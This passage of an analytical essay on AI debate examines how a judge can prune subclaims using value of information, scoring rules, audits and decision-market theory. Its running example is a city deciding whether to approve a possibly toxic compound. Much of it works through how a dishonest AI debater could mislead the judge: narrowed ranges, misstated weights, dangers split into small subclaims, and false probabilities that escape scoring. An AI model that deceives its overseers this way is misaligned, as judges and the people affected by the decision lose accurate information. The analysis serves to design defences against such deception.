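An opponent can undo an omission by naming the missing option, if it thinks of it. A debater arguing for rejection has a reason to look, since the city will approve the compound unless a check finds it toxic. The judge can help by working out how good a missing option would have to be to justify the check. Here, it would have to beat rejection by more than 10 points if the compound is toxic. Asking whether the city has an option that good is much easier than asking whether anything has been forgotten.

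Adding an option can also hide a crux. At the honest probability of 0.2, a debater could propose approving the compound with a filter and claim that this is worth 8 points whether or not the compound is toxic. That option becomes the default, and the check appears to be worth only 1.6 points. If the filter does not work, the city may poison people. But the opponent can challenge the debater's claim about the filter.

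People overlook criteria and options even when nobody is deceiving them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite earlier work finding that firms often consider too few criteria when they compare strategies. Forgetting a criterion has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* recommends deciding what one values before listing options, because options matter only as a means to those values. A council that had written down "no one should fall ill from what is already in the reservoir" would probably have thought of the clean-up.

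### Who should supply the weights

The case for taking weights out of the debaters' hands has four premises:

1. The weights can decide whether the rule keeps a crux, even when everyone agrees on the facts.
2. The right weights are the ones that the people who live with the outcome would accept, because the city is deciding on their behalf.
3. The debaters' greater knowledge of the facts does not give them authority over what those people value.
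4. A debater may gain by misstating the weights, and evidence about the compound cannot expose it.

If all four hold, the judge or the residents should supply the weights, and the debaters only the facts. Montibeller describes a similar division of labour in public policy, where analysts use expert judgment when evidence is missing but get preferences and priorities from policy makers and communities.

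The arithmetic above supports the first premise, and the last follows from the definition of a weight. The claim about whose weights are right is hard to apply, because the people affected may include towns downstream and children not yet born, and somebody has to speak for them. The judge is a reasonable source of weights only if it knows and shares the residents' priorities, and a language model or a contractor hired to judge many debates may not.

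The claim about authority is the easiest to attack, because people often do not know their own weights. The students who weighted flats were stating their own preferences, and almost none of them revised those weights correctly. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes people often make. An AI system that had studied the residents' past choices might predict what they would say after careful thought better than a quick survey could.

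Forbidding such predictions would be wasteful, but they are factual claims about the residents, so the residents can check them. A debater could say, "If you asked residents how many illnesses would cancel out the benefits of this treatment, most would say about 110." The council could then ask a few dozen of them. This lets the debater help residents work out their values while leaving the final decision about those values to the residents.

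### When the residents disagree

Some residents may put the loss at 30 points and others at 200, and many will have no firm view. A cautious rule prunes a subclaim only if its value is below the checking cost under every weight the residents would accept. With losses from 30 to 200 and the honest probability, the check is worth between 6 and 8, so the rule keeps the subclaim. A debater who insists on a loss of 9 points achieves nothing, because the rule still applies the residents' other weights.

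The rule should also require that every accepted weight favours the same default decision, because people can agree that a check is not worth its cost and still disagree about what to do without it. Suppose one group puts the gain at 10 and the loss at 9, and another puts them at 2 and 90. The check is worth 1.8 to the first group and 1.6 to the second, but without a check the first would approve and the second would reject. Each group's figure assumes that the city will follow that group's preference, and the city cannot follow both. A check can settle this dispute, since both groups would approve a compound they knew to be safe and reject one they knew to be toxic.

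This caution leads to unnecessary checks. Suppose a check on the water's taste is worth 0.5 points to most residents and 3 to a few. The rule requires the check, and most residents lose a net 1.5 points. If the values add up, they would lose 15 points over ten such disputes, more than the 8 that the toxicity check is worth.

People with extreme values also gain a lot of influence. With a loss of 90, the rule keeps the toxicity check if the probability is above about 1 in 45. If the council accepts a single resident's figure of 9,000, the rule has to keep the check at any probability above 1 in 4,500. The council therefore has to decide which weights are acceptable, preferably before the debate starts and before anyone knows which subclaims those weights would keep from being pruned. It also has to try weights in the middle of each range, not only at the ends. For instance, a weight on the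 treatment's price affects approval whether or not the compound is toxic, and the value of the check can peak at a weight between the two ends.

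## Narrow ranges and checking one claim at a time

A judge who distrusts a debater's single estimate may ask for a range instead, but a range can mislead too. In a one-way sensitivity analysis, analysts move one input from its lowest stated value to its highest while holding every other input at its best estimate. They see how far the result moves and whether the best option changes. A tornado diagram shows each input's result as a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top. A judge might use this diagram to prune, dropping any subclaim whose bar never reaches the point where the decision changes.

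### A range that stops short of the threshold

Suppose a debater who wants approval puts the probability of toxicity between 0.01 and 0.05, with a best estimate of 0.03. Approving a safe compound gains 5 to 15 points, with a best estimate of 10, and approving a toxic one loses 45 to 180, with a best estimate of 90. At the best estimates, the expected value of approval is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 90 = 7 points.

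| Input | Stated range | Average payoff of approval | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if safe | 5 to 15 | 2.15 to 11.85 | 9.7 |
| Loss if toxic | 45 to 180 | 8.35 to 4.3 | 4.05 |
| Probability of toxicity, debater's range | 0.01 to 0.05 | 9 to 5 | 4 |
| Probability of toxicity, honest range | 0.01 to 0.40 | 9 to −30 | 39 |

Rejection is worth 0, so the decision changes only where a bar crosses 0. The toxicity bar crosses 0 at the threshold of 0.10, and the debater's range stops well short of that. Toxicity has the shortest of the three bars under the debater's range but by far the longest under the honest range, where the best option switches from approval to rejection partway along the bar.

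The two ranges start at the same value, so the debater only had to leave out the upper values. The debater may even have a respectable study for every number it included. The judge can respond by asking what evidence rules out 0.10, the value at which the decision changes.

A fixed convention would stop debaters from choosing the range, but it could still hide the crux. *The economic burden of brucellosis in Western Iran*, a study of what an infectious disease costs patients, moved each type of cost 20% up and down, which is a reasonable way to see which costs contribute most to a total. Applied to the city's honest estimate of 0.2, this convention gives a range of 0.16 to 0.24. The city would reject the compound throughout that range, so toxicity would look irrelevant even though checking it is worth 8 points.

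### Learning a probability and learning a fact

At a probability of 0.03, the exact figure doesn't affect the decision, because approval is the best option anywhere below 0.10. But learning whether the compound is toxic is worth 0.03 × 90 = 2.7, which is more than the check costs. This is because the check moves the probability to 0 or 1, rather than to another value within the debater's range, and at 1 the city avoids a loss of 90.

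With the narrow range, the debater therefore fools a judge who prunes by the tornado diagram, but not one who calculates the value of information from the debater's best estimate. To fool the second judge, the debater would have to state a probability below about 0.022, the cutoff on the value curve.

*Decision making under uncertainty* makes a related criticism of sensitivity analysis in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints. Whether a plan stays best over a wide range of inputs has little to do with whether it is best when the inputs are uncertain. In the city's case, approval beats rejection at every probability in the debater's range. But that comparison leaves out checking first, which averages 9.7, or 7.7 after paying for the check, while approving at once averages 7.

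The range does affect the value of information when the debate can settle only how likely the compound is to be toxic. Suppose the compound belongs to one of two chemical families, and chemists can tell which. In one family 1% of compounds are toxic, and in the other 40% are. An honest overall estimate of 0.2 implies about a 49% chance that the compound belongs to the riskier family. The city rejects by default, but if it learned the compound was in the safer family, it would approve and gain 9 points on average. The chance of that is about 51%, so learning the family is worth 0.51 × 9, or about 4.6 points.

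If a debater persuades the judge that only 5% of the riskier family is toxic, the city would approve whichever family is involved, so finding out which one appears to be worth nothing. The judge then prunes the subclaim because of the narrow range, despite using the right formula.

### Comparing the measures on medical decisions

Medical research usually resembles the question about chemical families. A trial can show how often an operation kills, but not whether it will kill a particular patient. Analysts have judged how important such inputs are by their distance from a threshold, the length of their bar on a tornado diagram, or the probability that learning them would change the decision.

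That last measure, like distance from a threshold, ignores how much changing the decision is worth. Suppose two suppliers offer the same compound, and the city's preferred supplier has a 45% chance of being the worse choice by 1 point. Learning which is better would change the decision 45% of the time and is worth 0.45 points. If the compound has a 3% chance of being toxic, learning whether it is toxic is 15 times less likely to change the decision but is worth six times as much. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) compared such measures on three published medical problems and argued that they can greatly overstate an input's importance.

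The throat cancer decision that Felli and Hazen reanalysed the following year shows how far the methods can disagree. The original analysts compared surgery, radiation and combinations of the two. Surgery followed by radiation came out best, with an average of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival (weeks in poor health count for less). Using conventional sensitivity analysis, they judged that the choice depended on five inputs:

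- how much combining the treatments improved disease-free survival
- the risk of dying from surgery
- the chance of disease-free survival after surgery
- quality of life after surgery
- quality of life after radiation

They considered the combined treatment's effect on survival the most important of these.

Felli and Hazen gave most of the inputs probability distributions, based on the ranges the original analysts considered plausible, and estimated the value of learning each one by simulation. None of the five was worth more than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about 1.3 weeks. The most valuable single input was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone. The original analysts do not seem to have varied it, since it does not appear in any of the sensitivity analyses Felli and Hazen list. Learning the most valuable pair of inputs was worth about 3.6 weeks, and learning all the uncertain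 inputs together was worth about 6.1 weeks.

Felli and Hazen report that conventional methods typically flag too many inputs and rarely miss an important one. If so, an honest debate that pruned by tornado diagram would mainly waste money on unnecessary checks. This pattern is little reassurance when a debater chooses the ranges, because the debater's errors will not be random. The throat cancer case also shows that an input can go unnoticed because nobody gave it a range.

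*The Application and Implications of Novel Deterministic Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2020) adds to the case against tornado diagrams. It warns that they can mislead, partly because analysts may set the ranges arbitrarily. Classic one-way analysis can also hide what happens between the two ends of a range, how likely those ends are, and whether inputs are correlated. The paper discusses three improvements: testing intermediate values, choosing those values from a probability distribution, and running a full simulation that includes the correlations. It describes the simulation as the most appropriate but says that simpler methods are sometimes enough. The drawback of the simulation for a debate is that someone has to supply a whole distribution for each input, as well as the correlations.

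### Ten small risks

Even with honestly reported numbers and the right formula, the rule can fail if it values each subclaim separately. Suppose a debater who wants rejection divides toxicity into ten subclaims, such as that the compound damages the liver or that it damages the kidneys. The compound is toxic if any of them is true. If the subclaims are independent and equally likely, each has a probability of about 2.2%, because ten such risks together leave an 80% chance that the compound is safe.

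The city rejects by default, and it still rejects if a check finds liver damage. If the check clears the liver, the probability of toxicity falls only from 0.2 to 0.18, so the city still rejects. The check has no value because it cannot change the decision, and the same is true of each of the other nine checks.

Checking several routes helps only if clearing them all would bring the remaining risk below 0.10. If the city checks *k* routes and approves when they are all clear, it gains 8 points on average from safe compounds. But with probability 0.8^(*k*/10) − 0.8, it approves a compound that is toxic by an unchecked route and loses 90 points. The value of checking *k* routes is therefore 8 − 90 × (0.8^(*k*/10) − 0.8), or zero if that is negative.

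| Routes checked | Probability of toxicity if all are clear | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.085 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |

Checking any five routes or fewer is worth nothing, but checking all ten is worth 8. A rule applied to one route at a time therefore prunes all ten, leaving the default of rejection in place. This is the outcome the debater wanted, and it gets it without stating a false number. The city loses 8 points, before subtracting the cost of checking.

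The result is worse if the judge treats pruned subclaims as false. The calculation then leaves out all ten risks, so the compound appears perfectly safe and the city approves it, for an average of −10, and the harm rises to 18. The aggregator should therefore keep using a pruned subclaim's probability even though the debate never examines that subclaim.

Whether the city should check the whole group depends on how many points the checks take. A single animal study that covers all ten routes for 2 points is clearly worth running. If each route needs its own 2-point check, the city would do better to reject the compound without checking it. Even if the city stopped as soon as it found a harm, it would run about nine checks on average, so checking would be worthwhile only if each check took less than about 0.9 points. An opponent who wants the compound checked should therefore look for a test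 that covers many routes at once.

Splitting also works when the default is approval, but it is easier to detect. Suppose the honest probability of toxicity is 5%, so each of the ten routes has a probability of about 0.5%. Checking one route is worth about 0.46 points, and checking all ten is worth 4.5. The values of the pruned subclaims add up to 4.6, which would alert the judge. When the default is rejection, the same sum is zero.

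### Two facts that are useless alone

Two subclaims are enough to produce the same failure. Suppose a different compound comes in two forms, one for hard water and one for soft. Nobody knows which form the supplier has in stock or which kind of water a new well will produce. The two facts are independent, and each is 50% likely to go either way. Approval has a value of +10 if the form matches the water and −10 if it doesn't, and rejection has a value of 0.

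Given what the city knows now, approval averages 0. If it learns only which form the supplier has, the chance of a match is still 50%, so approval still averages 0. Learning only the type of water doesn't help either. But a city that learns both facts can approve when they match and reject when they don't, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. The two checks together cost 4, so the city should run both.

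A tornado diagram would show no bar for either fact. With one probability fixed at 0.5, moving the other from 0 to 1 leaves the average payoff at 0. Recursion has the same problem, because a debate picks one subclaim at a time. Settling either fact would make the other worth 5, but a rule that looks only one step ahead would never choose to settle either one.

Subclaims can also overlap, so the value of one depends on what else the debate will examine. If two studies would each settle whether the compound is toxic, each is worth 8 alone, but the pair is still worth only 8 because either study is redundant once the city has the other. A rule that pruned each study on the assumption that the debate would examine the other would lose both.

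### Valuing claims in groups

The remedy is to calculate the value of information for groups of subclaims. The formula stays the same, except that *X* now stands for all the answers in a group. This is difficult because there are so many groups. Ten subclaims form 1,023 possible groups, and the 28 questions that Reber and colleagues found for a basketball game would form about 268 million. Testing only pairs takes much less computation and would catch the hard-water example, but it would miss the ten-routes example, where the smallest valuable group has six members.

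Each group's value can also be slow to calculate. Heath and colleagues describe the standard two-layer simulation. The analyst draws one possible set of answers for the group, then simulates everything else many times to find the best option given those answers. The analyst repeats this for many sets of answers and averages the results. With 1,000 draws in each layer, one group takes a million runs of the model, and all 1,023 groups take about a billion.

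Heath and colleagues favour a newer, regression-based method. The analyst runs the model on one large random sample of inputs, then fits a curve for each option that predicts its payoff from the inputs in the group. The analyst takes the highest predicted payoff for each case in the sample and averages them. Subtracting the average payoff of the default decision gives an estimate of the group's value. This requires much less simulation because every group uses the same sample, but it does not reduce the number of groups.

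A debate can avoid searching through all the groups by first calculating the value of learning everything and the value of learning only the subclaims that the rule keeps. The difference is the most that any group of pruned subclaims could add, because extra information never has negative value. If the difference is smaller than the cost of the cheapest check, the pruning is safe, provided the inputs are honest. The difference is 8 for the ten routes and 5 for the hard-water example, so this test flags both. A large difference does not prove that checking a group is worth the cost, but it is a reason for the judge not to prune yet. The test also takes fairly little computation when the rule keeps few subclaims, because the value of learning every input is usually easy to calculate numerically, as Heath and colleagues note.

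However, valuing subclaims in groups gives a debater more to misstate. A full description of ten true-or-false subclaims and how they are related needs 1,023 separate probabilities. Assuming independence reduces this to ten. Felli and Hazen assumed it for the cancer case, where they thought it unlikely to affect their comparisons, but it could matter a lot for the compound. If all ten kinds of damage came from the same breakdown product and always occurred together, each would have a probability of 0.2, and checking any one would be worth the full 8 points. Independence is a factual claim, so the opponent should be able to challenge it.

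Technical settings can also change how much an input appears to be worth. Heath and colleagues describe a shortcut for valuing a single input. The analyst sorts the simulated cases by that input, cuts the list into blocks, and picks the best option in each block. The input appears to be worth almost nothing if there are very few blocks, and nearly as much as learning everything if there are very many. A debater who chose the number of blocks could get either result, so the judge should fix the method before the debate starts. The method also needs to be sound, since *Identifying key parameters in cost-effectiveness analysis using value of information* (2006) found that the generally recommended way of valuing single inputs gave biased values and ranked inputs incorrectly.

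### What interested analysts do with their inputs

Drug companies often pay for studies of whether their own products are good value, and these studies give some idea of how analysts behave when their sponsor has a stake in the result. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 cost-effectiveness studies published between 1976 and 2021, about 30% of them sponsored by industry. The usual measure is the extra cost of each quality-adjusted life year, meaning a year of life scaled down for poor health. Some health systems will pay only up to a threshold. Sponsored studies had about twice the odds of reporting a cost below $50,000, and more than three times the odds of reporting one below $150,000. For products that worked better than the alternative but cost more, sponsored studies reported a 33% lower cost per quality-adjusted life year. These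 comparisons adjust for the disease and the study's design.

The gap does not show that anyone meant to mislead. Companies may pay mainly for studies of products they already expect to do well, and they may leave disappointing results unpublished. The registry also did not record whether each study compared the product with an appropriate alternative. *Economic Evaluations of Algorithm-Enabled Remote Monitoring of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a review of heart-device studies, sensibly treats manufacturer funding as a reason to examine the assumptions carefully, but not as proof of bias in itself.

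One finding suggests that the choice of inputs contributes to the gap. Sponsored results were 35% lower in studies that used models, which draw their inputs from many sources. Xie and Zhou found no significant difference in studies based on the patients in a single trial, where analysts have less freedom. But there were only 596 trial-based studies, and the estimate was uncertain enough to allow a gap of up to 20%.

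Smaller reviews looked at the inputs directly. *Sponsorship bias in base-case values and uncertainty bounds of health economic evaluations* (2018) compared 10 industry-funded studies of shingles vaccination with 11 others. Although both groups used the same data sources, the industry-funded studies assumed that protection lasted longer and that more patients would develop lasting nerve pain. They also gave narrower ranges for how long protection lasts, the closest real parallel to the debater who stops at 0.05. *Sponsorship-related outcome selection bias in published economic studies of triptans* (2012) found a similar pattern for a class of migraine drugs. Twelve studies derived nine measures of effectiveness from the same pooled trial results. All 11 studies with industry links used a measure that favoured the sponsor's drug.

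The evidence is weaker for value weights. Health economists score health states on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death, and these scores largely determine how much a treatment appears to be worth. *Differences in the Selection of Health State Utility Values by Sponsorship* (Hendrix, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores used for 31 health states in studies with and without industry funding. Only one of the 31 comparisons showed a significant difference, about what chance alone would produce. The paper found only limited evidence that sponsored studies choose favourable inputs, although Xie and Zhou cite it as evidence that they do. It also found that published scores for the same state often differed by more than 0.5, so an analyst who wanted a favourable score could usually find one to cite.

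General quality ratings do not reliably reveal favourable inputs. The industry-funded shingles studies scored as well as the others. Ngo's *A Comparative Assessment of ICER-Sponsored Versus Pharma-Sponsored Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* compared 15 pairs of studies, each pair covering the same drug. In each pair, an independent American institute produced one study and a drug company sponsored the other. Results within pairs differed by under 1% to 4,268%, and in 14 pairs the two studies used different clinical inputs. Yet both groups had a median quality score of 90 out of 100. A judge who checks only whether a debater's analysis is thorough and well documented could easily miss a range that is too narrow.

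NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, has had something closer to a debate, because for many products the manufacturer and an independent academic group each submitted an analysis. *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (Chauhan, Miners and Fischer, 2007) compared 32 of these pairs. Manufacturers did not consistently claim larger benefits for their own products than the academics did. They gave the alternative treatment a larger benefit than the academics did in only 7 of 29 cases, and gave their own product a higher cost than the academics did in only 9 of 32. An opponent who checked only the claims about the new product's benefits would have missed much of the difference between the two analyses.

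More recently, NICE's committees have moved towards the independent figures. The figure a committee used for its decision was closer to the independent group's in 70% of topics in 2024–2025, up from 55% the year before, according to *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) by the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association. The association objects that committees sometimes count the same uncertainty twice, by making cautious assumptions and then demanding a lower cost.

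Chauhan and colleagues hoped to trace the disagreements to particular inputs, such as drug prices or the risk that a disease gets worse. The two sides had built such different models, and often described them so poorly, that the researchers could compare only the length of time each analysis covered, where they found no significant difference. A judge in an AI debate can avoid this problem by requiring both debaters to put their numbers into the same model, so that every disagreement appears as two values for the same input.

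## Why a false estimate can go unpunished

A false probability does harm only if the judge believes it, and a judge who considers the debater's motives has good reason not to. Suppose a debater who wants approval would say 0.02 whether the true probability of toxicity was 0.02, 0.2 or 0.9. The judge then learns nothing about the compound from hearing "0.02". A rational judge would ignore it, keep an independent estimate of 0.2, value the check at 8 points and run it.

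### What a debater can gain by talking

Even a debater who knows for certain whether the compound is toxic cannot persuade this judge to skip the check with words alone. Suppose some statement led to approval without a check. Every debater with a toxic compound would make it, because a check would mean defeat. At least one in five compounds described that way would then be toxic, so the judge would do better to check. Talk alone therefore leaves the debater with an 80% chance of approval, the same as if it had said nothing.

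*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies speakers who want the same thing whatever the truth is, such as a salesperson on commission. Talking can get such a speaker a better result than silence only if some way of revealing information would guarantee a result at least that good, even in its worst case. If the city could not check at all, it would reject the compound by default. Any way of revealing information must sometimes leave the estimate at 0.2 or higher, where the city rejects, so talk would gain the debater nothing.

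However, a judge who disbelieves debaters' estimates also has to ignore the honest ones. For one subclaim this hardly matters. If the probability really is 0.02, the unnecessary check leaves the city 0.2 points worse off. But a judge who distrusts every number has to rely on their own estimates, which may be poor, or check everything. Checking all 28 questions from the basketball example would use 56 points.

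Some judges are also far more trusting than this. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports experiments in which an AI judge heard either a debate or a single adviser. In one pairing of Claude models, the judge agreed with the single adviser every time, and so was right 60.8% of the time. An opponent might have made the judge more careful, but some debate rules require judges to trust the debaters to a degree. In *Writeup* (2019), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and to accept any claim on which both agreed. Under that instruction, a false estimate of 0.02 stands unless the opponent disputes it.

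A judge could instead listen first and then decide whether to check. Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, models a biased speaker and a listener who can pay to learn whether a statement is true. The speaker doesn't know how much checking will cost the listener. Speakers with good news tell the truth, and those with bad news lie by imitating them. Some lying persists however low the cost of checking falls, because if nobody lied, the listener would have no reason to check and lying would become worthwhile again. The listener still does better than without the ability to check, partly because the risk of exposure can deter speakers with middling news.

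### Choosing evidence without lying

A debater who cannot lie can still sway a judge by choosing what evidence to produce. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example, in which a prosecutor must report an investigation's result honestly but can design the investigation. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that yields the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent.

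The option to check makes the city's judge harder to manipulate. The city approves without a check only if the probability of toxicity is at most 1/45 (about 0.022), the pruning rule's lower cutoff.

Suppose the debater designs a test that passes every safe compound and a fraction *x* of the toxic ones. After a pass, the probability of toxicity is 0.2*x* / (0.8 + 0.2*x*). Setting this equal to 1/45 gives *x* = 1/11. The city approves every compound that passes, so the chance of approval is 0.8 + 0.2/11, or about 82%. Every compound that fails is toxic, and the city rejects it.

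No other test does better, because each toxic compound must be hidden among at least 44 safe ones to escape a check. With 80% of compounds safe, at most 0.8/44 of all compounds, or 1.8%, can be toxic and escape. The debater therefore gains less than 2 percentage points over saying nothing. With a credulous judge, stating 0.02 would have raised its chance to 100%.

With this test, the city averages about 6.4 points, compared with 6 if it runs its own check, because the debater has already done most of what the check would do, at no charge to the city. If the city had no way to check, the debater would only need to bring the probability down to 0.1. The debater could then pass four in nine of the toxic compounds and win approval 89% of the time, leaving the city with an average of 0. The option to check is therefore worth about 6.4 points to the city, even though the city never uses it.

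*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) finds the same pattern in a general model where the listener can buy more information after hearing the speaker. The speaker reveals enough that the listener never buys any. With two possible states and two actions, the listener benefits from having the option to buy. With more actions, the option can leave the listener worse off. If the listener tends to react more strongly than the speaker would like, the speaker makes the evidence less precise to prevent an extreme decision, and does so more as information gets cheaper for the listener to buy.

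In that model, the price of information depends on how much it changes the listener's beliefs. With a flat fee, which is closer to the city's check, the speaker may prefer to let some checks happen. *Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that sells products at a price of 0.6, with quality uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. If customers cannot verify quality, the shop recommends everything above 0.2. It sells 80% of its products, and customers gain nothing on average. If customers can pay 0.01 for a check that works nine times in ten, the shop recommends only products above 0.34, and advises customers to buy immediately if the quality is between 0.50 and 0.92. Customers verify the other recommended products. Sales fall to 51.6%, and the average customer gains 0.0755.

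A judge can get better evidence by promising to be stricter than the pruning rule requires. *Testing, disclosure and approval* (2020) shows that applicants may disclose less to a certifier who cannot commit to an amount of testing. Suppose the city commits to checking unless the debater's evidence brings the probability of toxicity down to 0.005, where a check is worth only 0.45 points. The debater's best test can then pass only about 1 in 50 toxic compounds. The debater still wins 80.4% of the time, slightly more than by forcing a check, so it has a reason to supply the test. The city's average rises to about 7.6. This works only if the debater can produce such a precise test cheaply. Otherwise the city has to run checks it would rather skip.

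*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) models the opposite risk, in which easier fact-checking leads a speaker addressing a large audience to reveal less. The result deserves little weight because the paper's worked example contradicts itself. It treats the same expression as largest at a belief of one half and as increasing from one half to 1.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

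Inference protects the city only if the judge has a decent estimate of their own. Another approach is to make false numbers expensive. A proper scoring rule is a payment for a stated probability that is highest on average when the speaker states what they believe. The quadratic rule charges the debater for squared error, as the Brier score does. If the debater states *s* but believes the probability is *q*, the average charge is:

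*q*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*² = (*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on *s*, so the debater minimises the average charge by stating *q*. Stating 0.02 while believing 0.2 adds 0.18², or 0.0324, to it.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a scoring rule that OpenAI researchers added to their debate rules in 2020. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The revised rules score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, and train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. Compared with the honest estimate, the exaggeration gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false. It loses about 0.09 points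 on average, so debaters do better by giving their honest estimate.

Every proper scoring rule needs an outcome to score an estimate against. If the debate examines toxicity, the judge learns the answer and can penalize the debater for the false estimate of 0.02. But that estimate causes the pruning rule to drop the subclaim, so the judge never learns the answer and can't score the estimate.

The outcome sometimes emerges later. If the city approves a toxic compound and people fall ill, someone could in principle revise the debater's score, but by then the AI system may no longer be in use. A debater that overstated the risk is even less likely to be penalized, because if the city rejects the compound, nobody drinks it and its effects are never observed.

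### The same problem in decision markets

Economists and computer scientists found this gap in decision markets, where experts bet on what would happen under each option and the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast. The market then cancels all bets on the other options, because nobody will know how those would have turned out. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), call the predictions about those options unscored counterfactuals.

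They illustrate the problem with a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes that A's true chance is 70% and that B's is correct. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, having improved only the forecast for A. The expert does better by correcting A to 70% and pushing B below that. The manager then hires A, the expert collects a reward for the correction, and nobody scores the lie about B. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* identifies two conditions for this problem: the market scores only some predictions, and the predictions influence which ones it scores. Pruning a debate by a debater's own probabilities meets both conditions.

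Othman and Sandholm formalised the problem in 2010. Chen and colleagues report that the pair proved no scoring rule can make every expert in such a market want to predict honestly if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any method that gives some option no chance of being picked.

They also found a remedy, in which the decision-maker gives every option at least a small chance of being chosen and divides each score by the chance of the option that was tried. If an option has probability *d*, an expert receives its score for that option, multiplied by 1/*d*, with probability *d*. On average, the expert receives the full score, as if the decision-maker had tried every option and scored all the predictions. An expert can no longer gain by steering the decision towards the options it has predicted well.

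In a decision market, the remedy requires the manager to sometimes hire the worse developer, and a city using one would occasionally have to approve a compound it believed was toxic. Debate has a big advantage because the city only has to examine a pruned subclaim occasionally, giving up 2 points each time without exposing anyone to the compound. An audit is such an examination, with the subclaim chosen at least partly at random from those the rule would otherwise have dropped.

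### How large the payments have to be

Debaters are harder to discipline than the experts this theory describes. Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about their scores, but a debater also wants a particular verdict, so the score has to outweigh whatever the debater gains by winning.

A lie can gain a debater at most one win, by turning certain defeat into certain victory. A debater who states 0.02 while believing 0.2 raises their average quadratic penalty by only 0.0324. To cancel the largest possible gain, the judge has to multiply the penalty by 1/0.0324, or about 31, with the result measured in wins. If the judge audits only a fraction of pruned subclaims, the multiplier has to rise in inverse proportion to that fraction.

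| Share of pruned subclaims audited | Average checking cost per pruned subclaim | Largest possible charge, in wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 31 |
| 50% | 1 | 62 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 310 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 3,100 |

Auditing 1% of subclaims adds very few checks, but the debater has to face a possible penalty of about 3,100 wins. In the running example, a maximum penalty of about 610 wins is enough at the same audit rate, because an honest debater already wins 80% of the time and the lie adds only about 0.2 of a win.

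Even the larger charge does not deter every lie. Suppose a debater believes the probability of toxicity is 0.06. Stating that number would lead to a check, which the debater expects to lose 6% of the time. Stating 0.022 avoids the check and adds 0.0014 to the quadratic charge, or 0.045 wins at a multiplier of 31. This is less than the 0.06 wins the debater expects to lose from a check, so the debater does better by lying. With that multiplier, the same is true for any debater whose honest estimate is between the cutoff and about 0.07. At the top of this range, pruning loses the city about 4 points, after subtracting the points the check would have used. A larger multiplier narrows the range but never eliminates it, because halving a small lie divides the charge by four, while avoiding the check remains worth roughly the same.

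Splitting a danger into pieces also reduces the penalty for lying about it. A debater who states a zero probability of toxicity when it believes 0.2 adds 0.04 to its average penalty. If toxicity is divided into the ten independent routes discussed earlier, each with a probability of about 2.2%, stating zero for every route adds only 0.005 in total. Barnes and Christiano describe a more extreme version, in which a dishonest debater builds a very long argument with a few flawed steps that neither side can find. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that such arguments may be trustworthy only when random checks would be enough to find a flaw. If one step in a thousand is false, checking a single step at random will miss it 99.9% of the time.

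The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare disasters. Stating a probability of 1 in 100,000 while believing it is 1 in 5,000 barely changes the quadratic penalty, so the penalty must be multiplied by about 28 million to deter an AI system from doing this to gain one win. The logarithmic rule is much more sensitive to very small probabilities, and its multiplier is about 2,400. Both figures assume that the judge always learns the outcome. If 1% of debates are audited, an audit would find a toxic compound only once in 500,000 debates, so an AI system might finish training without ever receiving the large penalty.

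### Noise and capped payments

Large, rare penalties make scores very noisy, even for honest debaters. With the 1% audit rate and the 3,100-win maximum, a debater who honestly states 0.2 loses nothing in 99% of debates. In the other 1%, the debater loses about 120 wins if the audit finds that the compound is safe and nearly 2,000 if it finds that the compound is toxic. The average penalty is about 5 wins per debate, with a standard deviation of about 89, so it takes roughly 32,000 debates to bring the standard error of the average down to half a win. Training would have to detect whether a lie gains or loses one win despite this noise.

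The judge can refund the average charge so that honest debaters do not lose out, but a refund does not reduce the variation in charges. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that transfers the market creator's risk to a third party, which could help whoever funds large payments to debaters. Debaters must still bear their own charges, because insuring them would remove the deterrent.

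A cap on the charge reduces the noise but requires more audits. In the running example, the judge has to audit about 6% of pruned subclaims to deter the lie if the cap is 100 wins, 38% if it is 10 wins, and 86% if it is one win. At 86%, the audits use up 1.72 of the 2 points that pruning was supposed to save. A human expert with limited money faces such a cap, as does an AI system whose training process clips extreme rewards.

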